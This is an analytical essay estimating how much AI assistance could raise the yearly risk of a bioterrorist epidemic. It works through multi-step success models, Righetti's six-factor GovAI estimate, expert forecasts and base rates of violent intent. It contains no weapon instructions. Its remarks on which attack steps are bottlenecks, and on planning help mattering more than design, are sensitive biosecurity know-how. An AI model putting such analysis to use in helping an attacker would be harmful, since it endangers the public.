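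The reversal happens because a strong actor is nine times as likely as a weak one to pass any single step, and this advantage multiplies with each step. Over five steps, the strong actor is about 59,000 times as likely to succeed, which is too little to offset the 120,000 weak attempts for every strong one. Over six steps, it is about 531,000 times as likely, which is enough to outweigh them.

The full model has a whole range of actors instead of two kinds. Suppose that the number of actors at power x is proportional to 1/x², so that twice the power means a quarter as many actors, and that all are equally likely to make an attempt. The expected number of successes at power x is then proportional to:

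(1/x²) × s(x)^N = x^(2N−2) / (x² + d²)^N

To find the power of the likeliest perpetrator, take the logarithm of this expression and set its slope to zero, which gives (2N − 2)/x = 2Nx/(x² + d²). Solving for x gives:

x = d√(N − 1)

With one step, the most likely perpetrator is the weakest actor, with power zero. With two steps, it is an actor of power d, and with ten, an actor of power 3d. In the ten-step case, actors at a third of d outnumber those at 3d by 81 to one, but each is about 3.5 billion times less likely to succeed. A different S-curve would change these numbers, and a steeper power law, with fewer strong actors, would raise the number of steps needed before the most likely perpetrator is a strong actor.

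This pattern matches Sandberg and Nelson's main result. They found that if a biological event happened, the perpetrator would probably be highly powered, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors "can quickly overtake" the stronger ones as the likely source.

Their result concerns who would be responsible if an event occurred. It does not make the event unlikely, since the total risk also depends on how often strong actors try. They may rarely try, because governments may fear retaliation and, as Amodei argues, skilled people usually have a lot to lose. But in the two-actor example, cutting the strong actors' attempts from one a century to one every thousand years would move the reversal by only about one step.

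### If AI shortens the chain

On these figures, the sceptics are right about attacks that require many steps. With eight steps, all 1,200 weak attempts together add about one expected success in 83,000 years, so we learn almost nothing about the danger by counting users. But each step that AI removes multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by ten and the strong actors' by only 1.1.

The change would be hard to see at first. Going from eight steps to six raises the weak actors' expected successes a hundredfold, but raises the total for both groups only from 0.0043 a year to 0.0065. Going from six steps to four raises the total about nineteenfold, to 0.127 a year, or one success every eight years. Someone who measured the total after the first reduction could reasonably conclude that AI had made little difference, and would then badly underestimate the effect of the second.

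AI could greatly raise a weak actor's chance of success without removing any step completely. If it doubled the chance at each of eight steps, from 10% to 20%, the chance of completing the chain would rise by a factor of 256. Tripling it to 30% at every step would raise the expected successes to 0.08 a year, about eighteen times the strong actors' total. If AI doubled the chance at just one step, the chance of completing the chain would only double. Amodei's report that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas is therefore difficult to interpret. If three of those areas were separate steps in one chain, tripling the chance at each would multiply the final chance by 27.

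The same reasoning weakens one of Mauroni's arguments, which relies on Milton Leitenberg's 2005 list of five things that a bioterrorist has to get right. Mauroni grants that an AI system without safeguards could help with the middle three, but calls the first and last big obstacles. Suppose that a weak attacker has a 10% chance of getting each of the five right. The chance of getting them all right is one in 100,000, so 1,200 attempts a year would lead to an average of 0.012 successes. If AI made the middle three certain, the chance would be one in 100, and the same attempts would lead to an average of 12 successes a year.

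Mauroni's position can still hold, but only if AI's help falls well short of making success certain or the two remaining obstacles are much harder than the rest. If attackers were certain to get past the middle three obstacles, keeping the yearly risk below 1% would require each of the other two to stop all but about one weak attacker in 350. That may well be true, but "big obstacles" is too vague to establish it.

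A weak attacker can also try again. In the model, a failure at any step ends the attempt, but someone with a 10% chance of passing a step has a 65% chance of passing it within ten independent tries. Ten tries at each of eight steps would raise the chance of completing the chain from one in 100 million to about 3%. Few people would persist that long, and every extra try costs money and gives the police more time to notice. But persistence can help a weak attacker as much as better technology, so it matters whether AI can keep a discouraged person going.

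### If one step is much harder than the rest

Real steps differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that actors are then limited mainly by the hardest one. Suppose a weak actor has a 90% chance of completing each of seven steps and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of completing the eighth. The overall chance is about one in 21,000. Making all seven easy steps certain would only about double that chance, while a tenfold improvement at the hard step would multiply it by ten.

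An AI system could therefore be extremely useful for most of an attack but hardly change the risk if it doesn't help with the bottleneck. Help with that one step could change the risk enormously. Improvement at the bottleneck, which tests may not cover, matters more than the average improvement across tests. Hailey Wingo, a co-author of the *Bulletin* article, told Transformer that AI's help with planning an attack could be a bigger near-term risk than its help with designing a weapon. Most evaluations focus on design and production.

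In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that a bottleneck rules out individuals with few resources altogether as a source of the worst disasters. According to him, Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged that a single, much harder step could overturn their conclusion about which actors matter most, and he thinks such a step exists. Nobody can calculate from an organism's design how it will spread in the outside world, he argues, so a developer would need slow, expensive testing that only a large programme could afford. He rates this step as tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and thinks neither biotechnology nor AI can make it easier because the obstacle is a lack of data about the world.

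If Montague is right, a million more chatbot users would add almost nothing to the risk of a global catastrophe, and governments should look for the few large research programmes that could cause one. He says Sandberg and Nelson argued that weak actors collectively pose most of the danger, but they reached that result only for short chains. For long chains, their conclusion broadly agrees with his.

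Montague's estimate of the difficulty spans a factor of a thousand and comes from reasoning about how organisms spread, not from a measurement. His argument also covers only novel agents with very large consequences, which leaves out attacks that kill thousands. An attacker might also release something untested. Montague replies that such an agent would probably fail to spread or not be truly novel, but likely failure gives little protection if many people try. At 1,200 releases a year, a 99.9% failure rate would still allow more than one success annually, and Montague's conclusion would hold only if the failure rate were closer to 99.999%.

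## The case for estimating group by group

A virologist and a school leaver who both want to cause an epidemic have different chances of succeeding, and they may not be equally likely to try. Using a single attempt rate and a single success rate for everybody hides these differences. The alternative is to divide people by skill, estimate both rates for each group, multiply within each group and add up the results. Each multiplication then covers only people who are roughly alike.

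Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance. He considered only epidemics, which he defined as outbreaks of a transmissible disease with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. He also limited the estimate to "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. It therefore leaves out the governments and organised groups that Hersman and Nelson consider neglected.

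### The six numbers

The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money to try. L is the share of them who could do the laboratory work, and O is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. R is the share who would make a serious effort in a given year. This share is narrower than the intent rate used so far, because it counts only people who would choose this one weapon. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

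Righetti estimated the first four numbers separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others who could afford an attempt. The table gives his central estimates, and the arrows show what he changed for a scenario in which AI helps attackers while companies add no new safeguards. In that scenario, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, and helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate as satisfactory.

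| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | People with STEM degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |

A is among the best-supported inputs because governments count degrees. Righetti started with the degrees American universities award each year, about 2,600 wet-lab biology PhDs and 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees. He allowed for retirement and forgotten skills, removed people who could not spend $10,000 to $100,000 on equipment, and scaled the result up to the world. His estimate of 150,000 PhDs is close to the 180,000 authors Sotos counted using a different method.

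Experts disagree far more about L. One earlier panel of twelve put a novice's chance of success at 0–5% and a highly skilled person's at 55–75%. Righetti also combined a forecasting survey with an estimate of how long would-be attackers keep going. He assumed that the number still trying falls by about half whenever the time doubles, so of those who put in one month, about a third last three months and 8% last a year. The median forecast for a STEM graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. The few who last a year account for 63% of the expected successes.

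On these figures, impatience cuts a STEM graduate's chance of success from 7% to about 1%, though Amodei thinks it offers little protection. This reduction helps but would not stop a determined minority. Righetti argues that AI could greatly increase the number of successful novices only if it let them succeed within three to six months, before most of them gave up.

O is the share of people who get through, although Righetti's summary table mistakenly describes it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Under that description, 67% of PhDs would fail compared with 33% of novices, which contradicts his argument that PhDs have an easier time because their work looks legitimate. His detailed table lists the same quantity as a success rate and multiplies by it, applying 65% to the 33,000 PhDs who could do the laboratory work to get 22,000 who could also carry out an attack.

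To estimate that share, he looked at attempts at other difficult crimes. Individuals who tried to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon succeeded in 21 of 82 recorded cases, or 26%. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 high-value heists. He then made an adjustment because anyone who had already managed the laboratory work would be more capable than the average plotter. In his text he settles on 50% for people without PhDs, but his tables use 26% or 33%. The choice makes little difference, since the present risk of an epidemic ranges only from 0.16% to 0.20% a year across the three figures.

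Righetti puts E, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, at about 20% for all three groups. He multiplied a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right one and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounded up the result of 16%. The forecasters he surveyed split into two camps on this question, so he relied mainly on private conversations with experts. He also left out details that might help an attacker. Readers therefore have to take an important step on trust, as they do with Kaufman's argument about technology.

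He based D on natural epidemics and chose an average of 2.5 million deaths. That average depends heavily on rare disasters. Most of his sources imply between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but if he ignored epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the figure would fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

### How many people would try

R is the hardest input to estimate. Righetti counts only people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make an epidemic weapon, not those who just tell a pollster that humanity deserves a plague. He used four kinds of evidence.

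The most direct evidence is the record of people who have sought biological weapons. One database lists 13 such cases between 1993 and 2024, excluding toxins, and about half of the people whose education is known had a degree. With some 21 million graduates over thirty years, that is about 0.01 per million graduates per year.

He also compared epidemic terrorism with other rare violence, such as mass shootings and suicides by airline pilots, and treated plots to assassinate American presidents as the closest comparison. There have been 32 such plots since the Second World War. His main text converts this into roughly 0.1 per million per year, which is about forty times too high. Thirty-two plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly eighty years is about one per 400 million person-years, the figure in his own appendix, or 0.0025 per million per year.

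A third method starts with Righetti's estimate of how many Americans hold views that could justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or a wish for industrial civilisation to collapse. He multiplied that by the share who support violence and the share of violent extremists in other movements who act in a given year. The middle estimate was one attempt per 2.1 billion person-years, or 0.0005 per million, with a 90% range from one per 120 million to one per 38 billion. He treats this as a lower bound because not every attacker has an ideology.

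The forecasting survey produced rates of 1 to 100 per million for PhDs and 0.01 to 100 per million for STEM graduates. Righetti treats the survey as an upper bound because some answers implied that one person in a thousand would try, which he found absurd.

From all this he chose a rate of 0.03 per million a year for STEM graduates, with a 90% range of 0.003 to 0.3. Once the assassination figure is corrected, only the survey's estimate is higher. If the rate applies to all 20 million STEM graduates, 0.6 of them would make a serious attempt each year, or 18 in thirty years. He estimates that the public record contains about two comparable cases in that time. He suspects that the record misses many plots, and some experts told him that ricin plots were more than thirty times as common as public reports suggest. His appendix, though, ends with a much lower figure than his table, one in a billion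 per person per year (0.001 per million).

He chose 0.3 per million for PhDs, ten times the rate for STEM graduates. He reasons that biologists are more aware of such weapons and more likely to think an attempt would work. Amodei suspects that skilled people are less likely to be murderous. Both could be right, because a biologist could be less likely than average to want mass death but more likely to choose a virus if she did. The first effect would lower the estimate and the second would raise it.

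### Results

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing every input at random from its range each time. In the middle result, 89,000 people could carry out such an attack today, and the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%). With AI's help, 981,000 people could do it, and the chance rises to about 1.0% (0.15% to 12.75%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, the chance would be 1.3% and expected deaths 52,000 a year.

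Anyone can check this with the rounded figures in the table. At present, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 capable PhDs. At 0.3 per million, they account for 0.0060 attacks a year. The same steps give 0.0020 for STEM graduates and 0.0007 for others. The total is 0.0087 attacks a year, and since one in five causes an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%. With AI's help, the three groups account for 0.012, 0.044 and 0.013 attacks a year, and the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1.4%. Both results are slightly higher than the published ones, which come from simulations across the full ranges.

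PhDs account for 70% of the risk today but would account for only 18% with AI's help, even though the risk they pose would double. STEM graduates' share would rise from 23% to 63%. On these numbers, a government trying to reduce today's risk would focus on people who work in laboratories, while one that expected AI to give this help would worry more about the general public. If O really were the share of attackers who get caught, today's risk would still be 0.17%, but PhDs would account for only 36% of it, and the risk with AI would be 2.4%.

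In the simulations, AI multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but the risk by only seven, because most newcomers belong to groups that are less likely to try. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that the two would grow in proportion. Righetti doubled R for people without PhDs, judging that more of them would try if they expected to succeed. Without that change, the risk with AI would be 0.8% instead of 1.4% on the rounded figures.

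Splitting people into groups makes a large difference to the answer. Treating all 220 million people as one population, with the same average skill and average willingness to try, gives a result of 0.04% a year instead of 0.17%. The pooled result is too low because it ignores that, in this model, the most skilled people are also the most likely to try.

The published figures are medians. Someone who has to act on a single probability should use the average, which is larger because a few of the simulated risks are very high. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape that Righetti assumes for most of his inputs, his median of 0.15% and his range imply an average of about 0.35%. With AI's help, the average would be about 2.6%. Expected deaths would be roughly four times the published figures, with or without AI's help.

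Righetti asked six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, to check his work. They spent about five hours reviewing a draft and entered their own ranges into the model. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year (range 0.01% to 1%), rising to 0.6% with AI's help (range 0.1% to 3.3%). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had seen his numbers before giving theirs. Some individual ranges did not overlap. The uncertainty grew at each stage, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

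### What happens if the rate is wrong

The multiplication argument usually starts from a rate of one in a million. Applied to every capable person in Righetti's model, that rate gives 0.15 attacks a year today and 1.43 with AI's help. One in five attacks becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 3% today and 25% with AI. With everything else in the model unchanged, the risk is about eighteen times higher than at his own rates.

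The next table shows the effect of several assumptions about R. All of it uses the rounded figures.

| Who would try | Yearly chance today | Yearly chance with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Righetti's rates, but AI encourages nobody to try | 0.17% | 0.8% |
| One in a billion for everyone without a PhD | 0.12% | 0.3% |
| PhDs no more likely to try than STEM graduates | 0.06% | 1.2% |
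| One in a million for everyone | 3% | 25% |

The lowest and highest results with AI's help differ by a factor of about ninety. By comparison, a twofold error in the number of STEM graduates, or in their chance of getting past the practical obstacles, would change Righetti's 1.4% by less than one percentage point.

A rate of one in a million is high but not ridiculous. It is above Righetti's own range for STEM graduates and at the upper end of the median superforecaster's range for them. When he raised the rate to one in a million for STEM graduates alone, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. When he also raised their laboratory success rate to about 10%, expected deaths rose above 100,000 a year. The two changes multiply, so a test that measures only AI's effect on skill would miss part of the danger if the same AI made people more eager to try.

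The table also helps explain why Amodei and the sceptics disagree. If people without PhDs have a rate of one in a billion, as Righetti's appendix suggests, nearly all the risk comes from PhDs, and AI matters mainly because it makes them better at what they already do. If the rate is one in a million, most of the risk comes from the general public, and an AI system without safeguards would be an emergency. Neither side has the evidence to rule out the other's rate.

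### Other forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters a similar question. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

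These figures are close to Righetti's, but they describe different events. The institute's estimate should be higher because it included accidents and did not restrict attackers to lone wolves, but lower because it required ten times as many deaths. The two estimates are also not independent. Righetti used the same survey to support several of his inputs, although he says he did not know its overall result when he made his estimate.

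The forecasters were wrong about the laboratory trial in which chatbots gave novices no significant advantage. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks. Of those with LLMs and the internet, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 27% with LLMs and 12% without. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, at 40% and 30%.

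Three months later, 65 of the forecasters revisited their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, thirty left them alone and nine raised them. The change was small, given that they had just learned they had greatly overestimated AI's help. They may never have thought novices were the main source of the risk, which would agree with Righetti's finding that PhDs dominate today. But the original forecasts varied widely, with a quarter at or below 0.005% and another quarter at or above 1%.

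The forecasters also said their median risk estimate would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, five times the rate without LLMs, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. So a fivefold gain in skill roughly doubles their estimate, and a tenfold gain roughly quadruples it. Righetti's model gives similar results. Raising only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 5% multiplies the total risk by 1.9, and raising it to 10% multiplies the risk by 3.1. The increase is less than proportional because the contribution from PhDs doesn't change.

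The trial suggests that models from mid-2025 produced well under the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, although his scenario involved a longer and harder task. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecaster expects 7% of novices with LLMs to succeed if the trial is repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They also note that AI has been improving on written tests faster than most forecasters expected, so those figures may prove too low.

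### Can anyone put a number on it?

Some specialists reject numerical estimates of this kind. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides a biological attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and examines how AI changes the chance of completing each one. It concludes that the data needed to estimate those chances do not exist, so estimates must rest on expert judgement. Tests of AI systems cover only a few scenarios and quickly go out of date. The paper argues against expecting a quantitative answer, partly because checking whether AI can design a dangerous pathogen would mean making one. It proposes that experts rate each step as low, medium or high instead.

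These ratings depend on expert judgement too, and they hide the size of a change. Yearly risks of 0.15% and 1.0% would both count as "low" on most three-point scales, although the difference in Righetti's model is 12,000 expected deaths a year. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* itself acknowledges that a risk manager who does not know the size of an increase will struggle to judge whether it is acceptable.

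The complaint that nobody can check the numbers is harder to answer. Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which says that comparing forecasts of rare events with the past provides little information. His own range illustrates the problem. The chance of thirty years without an epidemic would be 96% if the true risk were 0.15% a year, and still 66% if it were 1.4%. Thirty years without an epidemic are therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower figure, which is barely enough to shift anyone's opinion, so a wrong estimate could go uncorrected for a lifetime.

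Experts can also reach very different conclusions from similar models, as Righetti says Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did on nuclear terrorism. That is a good reason to distrust any single total, but a weaker objection to the model, because two people who estimate the same six inputs can see where they disagree. In the exchange between Righetti and his reviewers, the superforecasters' range for how many STEM graduates would try was about three times as high as his, while their estimates for most other inputs were close.

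Splitting an event into steps can make the estimate too low, because people tend to judge each step as if success at the earlier ones told them nothing about the attacker. Righetti warned his reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy". In his text, allowing for the ability of people who had already succeeded in the laboratory raised a novice's chance of overcoming the practical obstacles from about 20% to 50%. An error of that size at each of three steps would make the final estimate about sixteen times too low. He reasonably corrected for this by judgement, but there is no way to tell whether the correction was the right size.

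According to Righetti, many specialists in terrorism favour a "semi-quantitative" approach, which combines simple models with a written discussion of the threat and a wide range of expert opinion. His report largely follows this approach, and he published the model as a web page where readers can enter their own numbers. The danger is that other people will quote the total without the range. He values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". That conclusion is much less firm than a dollar figure makes it appear, because the 90% range for the underlying risk spans a factor of 85.

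The best reply to the sceptics is that anyone making decisions about AI has to take a view on the risk. A company that releases a model without safeguards is treating the added risk as acceptable, and one that pays for safeguards is treating the reduction in risk as worth the cost. An explicit estimate at least shows the assumption behind the choice. Comparisons drawn from the risk model also vary somewhat less than its totals. Across the assumptions in the last table, AI multiplies the yearly risk by about 2 to 18, a wide range but much narrower than the ninetyfold spread in the risk itself.

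Righetti expects R to remain harder to estimate than the other inputs. Government agencies might estimate it better than public researchers, because they may hold unpublished records of foiled plots.

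## Whether there is a stable rate to multiply

Righetti's result depends more on how many people would try than on anything else he estimated, and he had to infer that number from other crimes, old plots and opinion. Anyone who multiplies an intent rate by a number of users has the same problem, because hardly anyone has ever had the means for mass destruction. Researchers have to start with something they can count, such as mass shootings, attempts to obtain terrible weapons or disturbing conversations with a chatbot, and then judge how far it is from a real attempt. They also need a reason to think the rate will be similar next year.

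### Violence that people can already commit

Righetti collected yearly rates for several kinds of violence that need little or no scientific skill. The table converts them to events per million people and shows how many events a year each rate would imply among 1.2 billion people, the claimed number of weekly ChatGPT users. The row on weapons is a rough calculation from a database he cites.

| Event | Rate per million people per year | Events per year among 1.2 billion people |
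|---|---|---|
| Homicides in the United States | 50 to 80 | 60,000 to 96,000 |
| Illustrative intent rate | 1 | 1,200 |
| Serial killers in the United States, 1980s | 0.3 | 400 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 0.3 | 400 |
| Mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Serial killers in the United States, early 2010s | 0.05 | 60 |
| Public mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 0.015 | 18 |
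| Recorded attempts to obtain weapons of mass destruction | 0.004 | 5 |
| Plots to assassinate an American president | 0.0025 | 3 |

One in a million is far below the murder rate but high for anything resembling mass destruction. At that rate, AI users would attempt mass destruction about twelve times as often as American adults commit mass shootings. Righetti expects attempts to cause an epidemic to be more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial murder or pilot suicides. If he is right about the comparison with mass shootings, the rate of epidemic attempts is below 0.008 per million, about a quarter of the 0.03 per million he chose for science graduates. He set his rates higher partly because he suspects that the records miss many attempts.

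Airline pilots are the most useful comparison because they can kill hundreds of people whenever they fly. Righetti counts six murder-suicide attempts by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024, or one per three million pilot-years, assuming about 333,000 pilots throughout. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1.4 million to one in 8 million, and it is probably higher than one in three million because there were fewer pilots in the 1970s. But a pilot can act in minutes, while an attacker who needs a weapon may have to stay committed for months. Airlines also screen their pilots, and nobody screens chatbot users in the same way.

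Counts of mass killings are much larger, but they record deaths, not intentions. The best-known American database includes any incident in which someone intentionally kills four or more people within 24 hours. *U.S. mass killings are down in 2025* (Boone, 2025) reports that a shooting at a Minneapolis school in August 2025 injured more than 20 people but did not qualify because only two died. The criminologist James Densley credited the emergency response, which did not change what the gunman intended. Many incidents that do qualify are far from an attempt at mass destruction. Of the 845 mass shootings behind Righetti's rate, only 158 took place in public.

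Counts of terrorist attacks have a similar problem because they leave out foiled plots. According to the *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), an annual report by the Institute for Economics & Peace, a Sydney think tank, the authorities foiled 97% of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68% of plots by adults alone. At these rates, 100 adult plots lead to about 32 attacks, and 100 plots involving minors lead to about three. Children and adolescents made up 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025, three times their share in 2021. If 100 adult plots were replaced by 60 adult plots and 90 involving minors, plots would rise by half while attacks fell by about a third.

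One country's rate also does not apply to another. Righetti cites research that puts the American rate of mass shootings at four to six times that of the rest of the world. At the rest of the world's rate, 1.2 billion people would commit 17 to 25 mass shootings a year instead of 100. For terrorism, a rate per person may not be the right measure at all. The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes 70% of the world's terrorism deaths in 2025 to four organisations, whose attacks depend more on wars and leaders than on the share of violent individuals in a population. In the West, lone attackers committed 93% of the fatal attacks in the past five years, so a rate per person makes more sense there.

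### Attempts to obtain weapons of mass destruction

The most relevant record is a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Righetti reports that it lists 581 attempts, of which 263 succeeded. Biological agents were involved in 130 of the attempts, and 48 of those 130 were by individuals acting alone. If the 581 attempts span about thirty years, when the world had roughly five billion adults, the rate is 0.004 per million people per year. For biological agents it is 0.0009 per million, close to the one in a billion in Righetti's appendix.

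Both figures probably undercount attempts, because state and local police in the United States do not have to report every ideological plot they stop. The figures may also overcount people who want to kill thousands, because someone who tries to get a small quantity of a chemical weapon may not have that aim.

A more serious problem is that such weapons were very hard for these people to get. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass destruction if the means were available, but only one in 250 of them thinks it worth trying now. The record would show 0.004 attempts per million people. It would show the same if only 0.004 people per million had the intent and all of them tried. If AI then made success look likely to everyone, attempts would rise 250-fold in the first case and stay the same in the second. We cannot tell which case is true from a record of people who mostly lacked the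 means.

There are good reasons to expect somewhat more people to attempt attacks if AI makes them easier. Righetti compares a person who thinks a weapon would take a year and have a 1% chance of working with one who expects three months and a 20% chance. The second person's chance of success per month of work is eighty times as high, so they seem more likely to start. But other things also hold people back. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists to work on anthrax and chemical weapons, which do not spread from person to person. A contagious disease might also have killed the people they claimed to be fighting for. Lone attackers may worry less about this because they have fewer allies to lose.

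Righetti estimates that about 450,000 Americans, or 0.2% of adults, hold views that could justify an epidemic. He reached this figure by comparing the popularity of online communities devoted to misanthropy, radical environmentalism and the apocalypse with that of political movements whose size pollsters have measured. The share is two thousand times the illustrative intent rate, but most of those people would never hurt anyone.

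The share of people with extreme views who act on them varies greatly by cause. By Righetti's figures, about one in 115,000 Americans who think suicide bombing can be justified carries out a jihadist attack each year. Among people on the far right who think political murder can be justified, about one in 650,000 kills someone. Among British environmentalists who accept rioting and property damage, the figure is one in 4.5 million, based on a single case. These estimates rest on a handful of attacks, but they differ by a factor of forty, so a rate taken from one group could be badly wrong for another.

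Jeff Kaufman could not say how many people think the world would be better without humans, but there is now some evidence that a few of them act on that belief. Al Jazeera's Arabic article *واشنطن بوست* summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of 17 American attacks between July 2024 and December 2025 whose perpetrators left written explanations. At least six fitted a pattern of contempt for humanity and a wish to see civilisation collapse. One attacker, a 15-year-old girl who killed two people at her school in Wisconsin, had written a manifesto called "War Against Humanity". Another blew himself up outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, because he believed that nobody should be born without consenting to it.

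Six attacks in eighteen months is four a year, or about 0.016 per million American adults. That falls between the rates Righetti chose for science graduates and for the general public. The figure is a minimum, because it leaves out attackers who wrote nothing and plots that the police stopped. But a teenager with a handgun is also very different from someone prepared to spend months on a weapon that could kill thousands, even if both hate humanity equally.

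### What twenty quiet years can rule out

We could instead look at people who already have the means. Suppose that 100,000 people have been able to carry out a mass-casualty attack for twenty years, and that none has tried. That would be two million person-years without an attempt. The figure of 100,000 is close to Righetti's estimate that 89,000 people could carry out such an attack today.

At an intent rate of p, the chance of no attempts in n person-years is close to e^(−np). To find the highest rate that the quiet record leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5%:

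e^(−np) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives np = 3.0, so p = 3/n, which is the rule of thumb used earlier. With two million person-years, the limit is 1.5 per million per year.

So twenty years without an attempt are compatible with a rate higher than the illustrative one in a million. The next table shows how likely such a record would be at several rates, and how long 100,000 people would have to go without an attempt before we could rule out each rate.

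| True intent rate per million per year | Expected attempts in 20 years | Chance of none in 20 years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 30 |
| 0.3 (Righetti's rate for PhDs) | 0.6 | 55% | 100 |
| 0.03 (his rate for science graduates) | 0.06 | 94% | 1,000 |
| 0.001 (his appendix) | 0.002 | 99.8% | 30,000 |

The upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate, and the mistake matters a great deal once AI enlarges the group. If ten million people became capable, an annual rate of 1.5 per million would mean 15 attempts a year, while a rate of 0.001 per million would mean one every hundred years. Both rates are consistent with the same twenty years without an attempt.

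If there were only 10,000 capable people, the limit would be 15 per million. If only one attempt in thirty ever became public, as some experts suspect for ricin, the limit for the original group would be 45 per million. The record also mostly covers people who refrained year after year, and a scientist who has gone nineteen years without attempting mass murder is unlikely to start in the twentieth. People who gain the same ability through AI will not have that history.

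Even an attack would leave the rate uncertain. By the same reasoning, one attempt in two million person-years would give an upper limit of about 2.4 per million. An attempt that early would be surprising if the rate were below about 0.03 per million, so the plausible range would still span a factor of about ninety.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies have evidence that criminologists lack, because people tell chatbots things they might not tell a pollster. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. At 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.8 million people.

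These figures show what a company can estimate and how imprecisely. None of them measures a wish to harm others, and it would be wrong to treat people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts as potential mass murderers. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can greatly change the result, and that later measurements may not be comparable. To catch a useful share of such cases, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms, just as a test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

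An intent rate of one in a million is 700 times rarer than the smallest of OpenAI's three groups. Suppose a company had a remarkably accurate detector that caught every would-be mass killer and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other users. At that rate, among 1.2 billion users, it would flag 1,200 real cases and 120,000 innocent people. If all the real cases disappeared, the number of flagged users would fall by only 1%, and the company would probably not notice.

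Counts of banned accounts measure enforcement, though they seem closer to the intent rate we want, since a ban usually follows something the user did. A company that tightens its rules or improves its detection will ban more accounts even if its users have not changed, and someone who opens five new accounts after being banned may be counted six times. A novelist who asks how a fictional terrorist would behave can also look suspicious. To estimate an intent rate, a company would need to know how many banned users were separate people, how many meant what they wrote and how many would have acted. It usually cannot tell from a conversation whether someone would have acted.

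Companies also know little about the people they are trying to stop. Transformer quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company admits to a "limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it has no access to some of the relevant information. Intelligence agencies may know more, but estimating an intent rate would require matching the plots they see with the conversations OpenAI and Anthropic see.

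A few attackers are known to have used chatbots. Las Vegas police said the man who blew up a truck outside a hotel there in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. Federal investigators said the Palm Springs bomber, who struck in May 2025, had used an AI chat program. Neither attack killed anyone but the attacker.

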